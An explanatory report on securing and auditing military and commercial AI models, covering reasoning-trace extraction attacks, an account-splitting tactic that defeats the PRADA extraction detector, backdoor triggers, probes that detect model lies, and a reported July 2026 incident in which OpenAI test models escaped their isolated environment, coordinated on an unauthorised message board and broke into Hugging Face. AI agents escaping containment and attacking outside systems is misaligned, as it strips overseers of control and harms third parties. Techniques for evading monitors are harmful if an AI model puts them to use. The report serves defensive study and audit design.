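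Another approach is to leave the answers readable but make them bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a way of choosing a teacher model's words so that a student model trained on them learns less. With a teacher that solved 80% of its test problems, the method cut the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. Most of the altered text looked reasonable, but it contained odd fragments, such as computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expects that someone copying the model could filter these out. An intelligence analyst who saw them would have good reason to distrust the whole answer.

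Commercial companies put most effort into hiding their models' intermediate reasoning. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that this protection could fail at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI has since strengthened it. According to OKdiario, the company trains its models to refuse to reveal their reasoning and runs separate classifiers over inputs and outputs, including data that a model passes to its tools. It also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it.

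In November, OpenAI published results from an internal test of these changes. Six AI models attacked the target and adapted their attempts to its responses.

| What the attack tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% succeeded | 0.2% succeeded |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% succeeded | 0.9% succeeded |

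OpenAI gives the first pair of figures in its own post, and Asianet Newsable reports both. The figures compare two different models, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model and some from the safeguards around it. The test also covers only the methods the six attackers came up with.

A copier needs many successes. Suppose it wants 100,000 pieces of reasoning from earlier requests and each successful attempt yields one. It would need about 185,000 attempts at a success rate of 54%, and 50 million at 0.2%. Alibaba's campaign against Anthropic reached three times that many exchanges in under three months, so a large company could plausibly make 50 million attempts. But they would all be attempts to extract reasoning, which are easier to recognise than ordinary questions about code. The 0.2% is also an average, and the successes might all come from one trick that nearly always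 works. An attacker who found such a trick could reuse it until OpenAI noticed.

Even if a model's reasoning were perfectly protected, an attacker could still collect its ordinary answers and use them to train a copy, or "student" model. Javaheri and colleagues found these answers just as useful as the reasoning when the attacker trains the student further.

### Watching for suspicious queries

PRADA, a well-known detector of model extraction, measures how much each of a user's queries differs from that user's earlier ones. In ordinary use, these differences roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who generates queries to explore a model tends to produce a different pattern, so PRADA raises an alarm when the differences no longer fit the curve.

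Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attack queries that it flags. A detector that flagged every query would have a recall of 100% but would be useless, so researchers often combine the two in a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 46.2%, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.462 / 1.462, or 63.2%.

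Schwarzer and colleagues tested PRADA against a lone attacker in an experiment they presented at a NATO-organised conference in Bath in May 2026. The target model read handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. The attacker could make up to 2,500 queries, and the researchers tried four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 accounts, each checked separately | No value | 0% | 0% |
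| 400 accounts, all queries pooled | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| 400 accounts, all queries pooled, 99% of them harmless | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

PRADA failed completely in the second arrangement because it needs at least 50 queries from an account to run its test, and each of the 400 accounts sent only six or seven. Lowering the minimum would not help much, since six queries are too few to test for a bell curve. When the researchers pooled the queries from all the accounts, PRADA had plenty of data and did better than it had against the lone attacker.

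In the last arrangement, the attackers hid their queries among harmless ones. If 1% of queries are attacks and a detector flags every query, it has 1% precision and 100% recall. PRADA's results almost exactly matched these figures, so it was flagging nearly everything. Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that 99 of every 100 alarms were false and that nobody could operate such a system.

This result understates the accuracy of the alarms. According to the paper's algorithm, the attackers sent the harmless filler queries from their own 400 accounts. An alarm about one of those queries counts as false in the table, even though it points to an account that the owner would want to close. If the alarms had been counted by account, nearly all of those about the mixed traffic would have been correct.

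The pooled detector has a different weakness, which the experiment barely tested. It analyzes all the queries together and cannot identify whose queries distorted the curve. On a working network, the stream would also contain queries from thousands of innocent users, and a detector that flagged nearly everything would flag theirs too. The owner would know that someone was probably copying the model but would need another method to find out who.

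The filler also adds traffic that the owner could notice. To make 2,500 attack queries only 1% of their traffic, the attackers have to send about 250,000 queries in all, or 625 from each of 400 accounts. If they sent them all in one day to a language model that serves 5,000 analysts at 50 requests a day each, they would double that day's traffic. Spread over 100 days, the queries would add 1%, which the owner could easily miss. The filler would be even harder to notice among the millions of connections a day that an intrusion detector might check, and the attackers could use compromised machines on the network as the 400 identities.

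These results come from testing one detector on handwritten digits, which are much simpler than drone footage or military network traffic. Schwarzer and colleagues mention another detector, FDINet, which looks for distributed attacks in a model's internal calculations, but they say such methods are often specific to one model and hard to obtain. Their experiment shows that an owner should not judge each account in isolation, but not how well a detector designed for coordinated attacks would work.

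Commercial experience suggests that such detection can work, but slowly. OpenAI connected the accounts in the July campaign by looking for shared patterns in their prompts. Tom's Hardware reports that the campaign began on July 1 and was fully disrupted by July 28, so the attackers had almost four weeks, including the two days when they sent most of their requests. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, but that figure excludes accounts in any campaign it has missed.

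Detectors of this kind need a record of past queries, which a military customer may not want its supplier to keep. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that monitors for misuse automatically without retaining customers' data. Such a system can flag a dangerous request as it arrives, but it would have more trouble detecting an extraction campaign whose queries look innocent individually and suspicious only when viewed together. A ministry that runs the model on its own network can keep the records itself, but it needs staff to study them.

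### Guarding the weights

An attacker who steals a model's weights can ignore every limit on queries. RAND (2024) worked out what protecting them would take after interviewing 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker it should withstand |
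|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take an opportunity when they see one |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The RAND study distinguishes 38 ways to get at the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND roughly averaged experts' opinions, which sometimes differed sharply, to estimate which attackers could use each method. The security levels are therefore informed judgements about what would stop a given attacker. A company could meet every SL4 requirement and still lose its weights to a state that had found a method none of the interviewed experts knew about.

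According to *Security*, another talk published by FAR.AI, the leading laboratories do not publish their security levels, and researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which should be enough to resist criminals and insiders but not a state. The companies do announce individual measures. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* mentions tighter access controls and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Encryption protects the weights only until the model runs, as on a drone.

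Two intrusions in 2026 give some idea of how hard AI companies are to break into. In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code in less than 72 hours, spending under $3,000 on AI. In October, the start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's salary data, meeting transcripts and internal messages about its most advanced models in less than 12 hours. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes both cases. Cathedral got in through flaws in ordinary business software that Anthropic used for sales and personnel. According to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software.

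Anthropic also said that Cathedral had not reached its source code or weights. Infobae concludes that the laboratories guard their models closely but run the rest of the business like any other company. That may be right, but the intrusions are weak evidence for it, because Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, whereas a hostile state would have tried to go further. Both companies also have a stake in how the intrusions are reported, since an alarming report helps Cathedral sell cybersecurity and a reassuring one benefits Anthropic.

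Size gives the largest models some natural protection. RAND notes that their weights take up terabytes, so a company has a chance to notice or block a copy on its way out. If the company limits all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, a two-terabyte file takes about 18 days to leave, while a drone recogniser with five million one-byte weights takes four seconds.

RAND's analysis also assumes that a model must be online to serve customers, which limits how far a company can isolate it. A ministry that runs a language model on a closed network does not have this constraint and could aim for a higher level of security. But the supplier usually keeps its own copy, and a thief can target whichever copy is easier to steal.

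### Insiders and suppliers

Several of the best-documented losses began with people the owner had chosen to trust. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a Mistral model. Neither leak required a break-in, because both companies had handed out the model file itself and relied on every recipient not to share it.

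The clearest proven theft by an employee took place at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, Ding uploaded confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account. According to prosecutors, Ding pasted the material into a notes application on a company laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped to avoid detection. Ding was authorised to use Google's network, so checking users' identities at login would not have revealed the theft.

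Ding took technical know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that some know-how can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recorder in a television in an executive meeting room, according to Infobae. The accusation is unproven, but the alleged target was conversation. The internal messages Cathedral obtained were also know-how, and they contained no weights. With a defence model, an engineer might remark that the recogniser does badly in fog, and an enemy could use that without seeing the model file.

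Security clearances reduce the risk from insiders but do not eliminate it. Jack Teixeira, a member of the US Air National Guard who maintained military computer systems, had a top-secret clearance when he posted classified documents on Discord. He pleaded guilty in 2024. The network was closed to the public, but he could carry its contents out on paper and in his memory. A frontier model is far too large to steal that way, but an insider could copy a drone's recognition model onto a memory card.

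An owner can make theft harder for a lone insider by requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights. If each of ten engineers has a 0.1% chance of deciding to steal the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. The chance that at least two do is about 0.0045% if they decide independently. The actual risk may be higher, because a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one engineer can ask for an introduction to another, and a careless colleague may approve a request without reading it.

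A two-signature rule works best where the model's weights stay in one place. Suppliers and maintenance crews need to load a drone's recognition model onto new machines, often in a hurry, and getting a second signature for every drone would slow them down. The ministry could instead give each crew an encrypted file that only the drone's own processor can open, so the people handling it would never have a readable copy, though the engineers who train the model still would.

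## How much access auditors need and what secrecy costs them

An inspector who checks the drone's recognition model is one more person who could leak it, so a ministry that wants to protect the model will offer inspectors as little access as it can. Auditors and owners disagree about how much access an audit needs.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which lets auditors only submit inputs and see the outputs, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, give two reasons. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their findings depend on which ones they think of. Black-box tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

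Suppose somebody at the contractor secretly trained the recogniser to ignore any vehicle with a white triangle on its roof. The recogniser could still pass a test on 10,000 ordinary photographs, because none shows a white triangle. An inspector with the weights could use the gradient to search for a small pattern that lowers the "tank" score across many different pictures. The search might miss the triangle, but the inspector would not have to guess the pattern in advance.

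### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside tests of commercial frontier models. They wrote the levels for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

| Level | What auditors can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including versions without trained refusals or safety filters | Its standing instructions, broad topics in the training data, a list of safeguards | Lowest, though a malicious auditor could misuse a version that refuses nothing |
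| AL2 | Also see the probabilities behind each word and train the model further on their own data | Also how the developer ran its own tests | Auditors could work out the model's size and design, and a leak of their methods for defeating safeguards would help attackers |
| AL3 | Also see and change its internal calculations | Also the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | Highest, because auditors might reconstruct some or all of the weights |

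Auditors would get at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. They propose reducing the risks of AL3 by keeping the weights on the developer's servers or having auditors work on site.

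The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so a defence ministry would have to adopt such levels voluntarily. For the drone's recogniser, AL1 would be fairly safe if the ministry also limited which results testers could take away. A tester could run 100,000 images in a guarded room and leave with a table of error rates. If the tester left with all 100,000 of the recogniser's labels, a thief could use them to train an imitation.

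### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

An auditor who cannot see inside a model might compensate with more queries or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well this works on three audit tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* For each task, they trained probes, small neural networks that do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it had, and how many parameters it had, a proxy for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

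| | Estimating fairness | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far do a model's average predictions for two groups differ? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
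| Least access | The prediction | The prediction | The text of the reply |
| Further access | The raw score, then three hidden layers | The raw score, then three hidden layers | Word probabilities, then six hidden layers |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 to each classifier | From 100 up to 3,000 replies by each language model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

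Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and output. The probes received them one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Additional queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is an average of outputs, which the auditor can already see.

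For the second task, the simulated developer cheated by returning the model's answer to a similar input that the model classified the opposite way. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Averaged over all probe sizes and query budgets, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, for a total of about 0.69 with full access. Queries beyond about 100 per model hardly helped.

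The lies came from an existing dataset in which researchers had told language models to deceive a user about true-or-false statements. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, a probe trained on 100 replies scored 0.92, slightly better than a probe trained on 3,000 replies without it, which scored 0.90. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 replies scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

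How much access an auditor needs also depends on the model. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on Gemma would give Mistral's auditors too little access.

With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. In one test, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. In that test, probes trained on the most data did no better than guessing for Llama and Mistral, and access to hidden layers slightly lowered the scores. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive.

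They conclude that access, queries and computing power can sometimes substitute for one another. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful, because a backdoor may escape a black-box tester who has even the entire training dataset. The experiment supports both views, depending on the task. Queries helped more than access in estimating fairness, but a probe limited to predictions could not detect manipulated answers with any number of queries.

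The small classifiers took only five numbers as input, so these figures may not apply to an image recogniser. Auditors might also learn more from the same access with a better method than these probes. The experiment did not test access to weights or training data.

In a 2025 auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to discover it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model through an API failed. The successful team had both, so the result does not show which one mattered. A ministry would want to know whether auditors need the training data, because an intelligence agency's data might expose its sources.

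### What a military tester should ask for

Much of what a tester needs to know about the drone's recogniser is an average, such as how often it misses tanks in snow. This resembles the fairness task, so the tester should ask for more images before asking for the weights. Suppose the recogniser finds about 90% of tanks both in snow and on grass. With n photographs of each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

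1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n).

That is about 8 percentage points with 100 photographs of each and 0.8 points with 10,000. Collecting 10,000 winter photographs of enemy tanks that the contractor has not used for training could be harder than getting permission to see the weights.

A tester who sends images to the contractor and receives only labels cannot tell whether the labels came from the drone's model or a better one. Internal access would help, but the tester could also pick a finished drone at random and show it the images directly. This would prevent most substitutions without revealing any weights.

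For a language model on a classified network, the lie-detection results suggest that auditors should ask for the activations of one hidden layer near the output. Even these need protection, because an auditor with the last hidden layer's activations and the scores for every word could calculate the final layer's weights with ordinary algebra. As under structured access, the ministry could run the probe itself and release only the verdicts. A few auditors would need much deeper access, preferably on site, to search for backdoors or hidden objectives.

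### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research. Goyal and colleagues describe their investigation as the only external one.

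METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions that OpenAI and the researchers agreed on, such as which models took part and whether they hid their actions. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the breach or OpenAI's planned repairs. The researchers could therefore describe what the agents did but not judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

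OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then extended it to six days over three visits after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. The researchers started with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning and had about 1,300 by the third visit. These records showed that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody could have reconstructed these events by querying the models afterwards.

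The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This kept a dangerous model out of reach, but it also prevented the investigators from testing how the model would behave in other conditions.

Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read much of the material. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

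A defence ministry could face a similar inquiry after a drone struck the wrong target. The ministry would need to have kept the drone's logs and the exact version of its model in a secure place where investigators could run the model. Otherwise, a later update could destroy the evidence.

### Access and publication

The researchers saw more than they could publish. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had affected how it wrote the report.

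Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One existing contract barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that established evaluators decide what to publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports.

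An owner can give an auditor full access to a model and still restrict the report. There is good reason to restrict parts of a report on a defence model, because an enemy who reads that an image recogniser fails in fog can wait for fog. But if only the programme's managers see the finding, they can ignore it. The ministry could give the details to cleared legislators and publish only which requirements the recogniser failed.

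### The Pentagon's withdrawn test reports

The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. On 30 July 2026 its director, Amy Henninger, withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a Common Access Card to see them, which requires an FBI background check.

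The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles". It said defence partners could still read the reports.

The worry is reasonable, since AI makes it easier to combine scattered details, but the withdrawal came too late to protect the old reports, which anyone could have downloaded for years. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the Pentagon had removed the links but that many of the files were still online on 17 August, and it posted its own collection. Restricting future reports would protect more, but it would conflict with the law.

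In an August letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cite section 139 of title 10 of the US Code, which says that if the annual report is classified or controlled, the director must also send Congress an unclassified version with no restrictions on its circulation (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). POGO cites another statute that requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website, and says the removal appears to break federal law. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) notes that Congress restated in its defence act for fiscal 2023 that keeping the test reports public is important.

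The office had followed the usual practice only months earlier, when it issued DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to satisfy section 139. The law also lets the office put sensitive findings in a classified version. If AI has made some unclassified details more revealing, the office could move them to that version and keep publishing its overall judgements.

Officials have briefly withdrawn the reports before. They took them offline after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but still gave printed copies to news organisations.

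The office had already lost much of its capacity to test. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut its staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%, according to Military Times. The exact number of posts cut is unclear. Warren and Norcross cite a fall from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The tables in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, add up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026.

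The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the reasons staff gave included cancelled programmes, mergers and decisions that some programmes no longer needed oversight.

According to the GAO findings quoted in the letter, the remaining staff took on programmes outside their expertise and lost access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track purchasing route. A recogniser bought through that route might therefore reach troops without an independent test.

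Warren warned that hiding reports of malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times that Congress now has less information for its purchasing decisions. The staff cuts probably do more direct harm, because a published report cannot reveal a fault that nobody tested for. But withdrawing the reports makes it harder for outsiders to see the effects of the cuts.

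The critics will soon have more power. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats take control of the congressional defence committees on 3 January 2027, and that most of the senior Democrats on the subcommittees are in line to chair them. Norcross is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for air and land forces.

### Ways to inspect a model without copying it

The simplest compromise is to have inspectors with security clearances work in the owner's building. This needs no new technology, but it takes staff and secure rooms. GAO found that the reorganisation had left the Pentagon's testers short of space for classified work. Inspectors also depend on the owner for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A ministry that can cancel an inspector's clearance has similar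 leverage, so another body, such as the legislature, should have a say in who inspects.

A secure enclave can protect both the contractor's model and the tester's images. Each side loads its data in encrypted form and only the agreed results come out, so the contractor cannot train the next version on the test images. Both sides would want to guard the machine against an interposer attack. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time.

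A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. For the recogniser, it could work like this:

1. The contractor gives the tester a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights that the contractor cannot later match to different weights.
2. The tester chooses the test images.
3. The contractor runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the reported labels.
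4. The tester checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Many such systems turn the model's calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so a false equation passes a check at a random point with probability at most d/p, where p is the number of possible points. If d is a million and p is 2¹²⁸, this bound is about 3 in 10³³. The contractor mixes random numbers into the proof to hide the weights.

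This would solve the problem of manipulated answers for a tester who sees only labels, but it would reveal a backdoor only if the test images happened to trigger it. The tester would also have to confirm that the drone carries the committed weights, for example by recalculating the code on the drone. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, so a small recogniser is a more realistic candidate than a large language model. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

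### When the supplier controls access

A government may also lack the right to inspect or alter a model it has bought. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Pentagon's contracts usually give it the data it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train users, but do not usually cover upgrades. The military has had similar problems with aircraft. GAO reported in 2006 that missing rights to technical data had limited the military's plans for maintaining aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22.

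With AI, the Pentagon also needs to check that new training data has not made a model worse. In August 2025 it published a guide to help its contracting officers obtain the necessary rights. Within five months it was in a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of an AI contract. It responded with threats and punitive measures, which a federal court declared unlawful in late March 2026 and blocked with a preliminary injunction. Trope thinks this undermined a coherent strategy.

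A ministry has more leverage before it signs a contract. It could require the supplier to give notice of every update, keep old versions for investigators and let government testers examine the model on site. It could also reserve the right to show the testers' findings to the legislature. Some suppliers would charge more or refuse to bid, so the ministry might demand the deepest access only for models that help select targets.

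Lawyers who review new weapons need some of the same evidence as auditors. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. States do not have to publish these reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell how thoroughly a lawyer examined the AI.

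The lawyer reviewing a drone that selects its own targets would need to know how often its recogniser mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones in the places where the army plans to use it. Black-box tests can measure that if the images are realistic. The error rate may change whenever the contractor retrains the model, so the ministry has to decide which updates require a new review. If the contract lets the supplier change the model without notice, the army could be flying a version that no lawyer has reviewed.

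## What happens when allies are given or refused a model

An army that buys the reconnaissance drone from an ally, like the lawyer reviewing the weapon, needs to know how often the drone's recogniser mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher. But the army cannot order the model's owner to open it for inspection. Its contract with the supplier also does not bind the supplier's government, which can stop deliveries.

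### Five ways to share a model

The owner can send an ally only the model's results, such as a map of the vehicles the recogniser has found. It can instead host the model and let the ally submit its own images, supply drones with the model sealed inside, or hand over the weights. The two countries can also train a model together.

| Method | Who can copy the model | Who can inspect it | Who can switch it off |
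|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | The owner; an ally that does not choose the inputs learns little | The owner; the ally can only compare results with what it finds on the ground | The owner, by sending no more results |
| Hosted use | The owner; the ally can train an imitation on the answers | The owner fully; the ally through black-box tests, or more if the owner agrees | The owner or its government, at once |
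| Sealed device | The owner; the ally, or an enemy that captures the device, can query it without limit and perhaps extract weights | The ally, through black-box tests that the owner cannot watch | The ally; also the owner, if the device needs regular keys |
| Weights | The owner and the ally, exactly | Both, though the ally may not see the training data | Each for its own copy |
| Joint training | Every partner that keeps the finished file | Every partner, except for data the others keep to themselves | Each for its own copy |

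The owner can keep some control over a sealed device by making the recogniser stop unless it receives a new key every 30 days. If the owner withheld the keys after a dispute with the ally, the drones would stop working after 15 days on average and 30 at most. The ally would have to accept the risk that a key might arrive late and its drones stop working during a battle.

Partners can train a model jointly without pooling their secret images. In federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, each partner trains the shared model on its own images and sends back only the changes to the weights. A coordinator averages the changes, giving more influence to partners with more images. Suppose three partners hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images, and their training changes one weight by +0.02, −0.01 and +0.05. The shared weight then changes by

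0.6 × 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.014.

The partners repeat this for every weight, many times. Each partner keeps its own images, but the changes it sends can still reveal something about them. An enemy inside one partner's network could also send changes that plant a backdoor in every partner's model.

### AUKUS, the F-35 and NATO's Maven

Australia, Britain and the United States have shared military models through their defence pact, AUKUS. In April 2023 they ran a trial at Upavon in southern England, in which drones and ground vehicles from the three countries searched together for military targets. According to the British defence ministry, the teams exchanged models and retrained them while the drones were in the air. That December the three defence ministers announced common AI algorithms for several systems, including the P-8A patrol aircraft, to process data from each country's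 sonobuoys (floating sensors that listen for submarines).

With a shared model, an Australian crew can use sounds that a British buoy picked up. But a hostile intelligence service that stole the model from any of the three countries would learn how all of them listen for submarines.

The United States shares less of the software in the F-35 fighter. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave the programme unless it got enough access to operate and upgrade its aircraft independently, and it signed the next agreement after receiving American assurances. But in 2009 a Pentagon official told Reuters that no partner would get the source code. Several partners instead prepare mission data, the files that help the aircraft identify enemy radars, in laboratories at Eglin, an air base in Florida. This lets them change what the aircraft looks for without seeing how all its software works. In March 2025 the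 programme office denied that the F-35 has a kill switch, but partners still depend on American updates and spare parts.

A partner can also lose its place, as Turkey did in July 2019 when the White House removed it from the F-35 programme for buying the Russian S-400 air-defence system. The White House said Russia would use the system to learn about the F-35's abilities. Turkish companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts, and the Pentagon expected to spend $500–600 million moving that work elsewhere. Turkey has since flown its own fighter, the Kaan. It had begun planning the Kaan years before its removal from the F-35 programme, so the removal did not prompt the project but gave Turkey a stronger reason to continue it.

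In March 2025 NATO's communications agency bought a finished product, a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, for the alliance's operational command. NATO said the purchase took only six months from setting out the requirement, and that the system's applications would include large language models. The command got common software without waiting for 32 governments to build a model together, but it now depends on an American supplier and on American export law.

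The models inside such a system can change for reasons unrelated to the alliance. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August 2026 New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools in its own Maven because of its dispute with the company. An ally that had tested its procedures with one language model would have to test them again with the replacement.

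### What American law lets an owner share

An American official who wants to show a classified model to a foreign government must follow the national disclosure policy. A 1992 Pentagon directive sets out its conditions. The disclosure must suit American foreign policy and military aims, and the recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does. The expected benefit must be worth at least as much as the information, and the official may release only what the purpose requires.

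The Arms Export Control Act also bars buyers from passing American weapons to anyone else without Washington's consent. This rule is easy to apply to a missile but harder to apply to a model. If Australia retrained an American image-recognition model on its own pictures and put it in a drone for export, the weights would mix both countries' work, and nobody could remove the American part. Since September 2024, an exemption has let approved companies and agencies in the AUKUS countries trade much military technology without individual licences, although some listed technologies still require them.

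The Commerce Department generally controls exports of commercial models, as it does other civilian goods with military uses. In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first American export control on model weights. The rule covered unpublished weights of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. That many calculations would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. The model a drone uses to recognise objects falls far below the threshold, though military export rules may cover it.

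The rule would have let companies based in 18 allied countries and territories receive such weights without individual licences, subject to conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule did not restrict the publication of open weights, and it did not treat use of a hosted model as an export of its weights, so an ally could have queried an American model freely even while the rule restricted access to the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the government abandoned this distinction between weights and use in June 2026, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models and to remote use of them.

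### From the Mythos release to the June order

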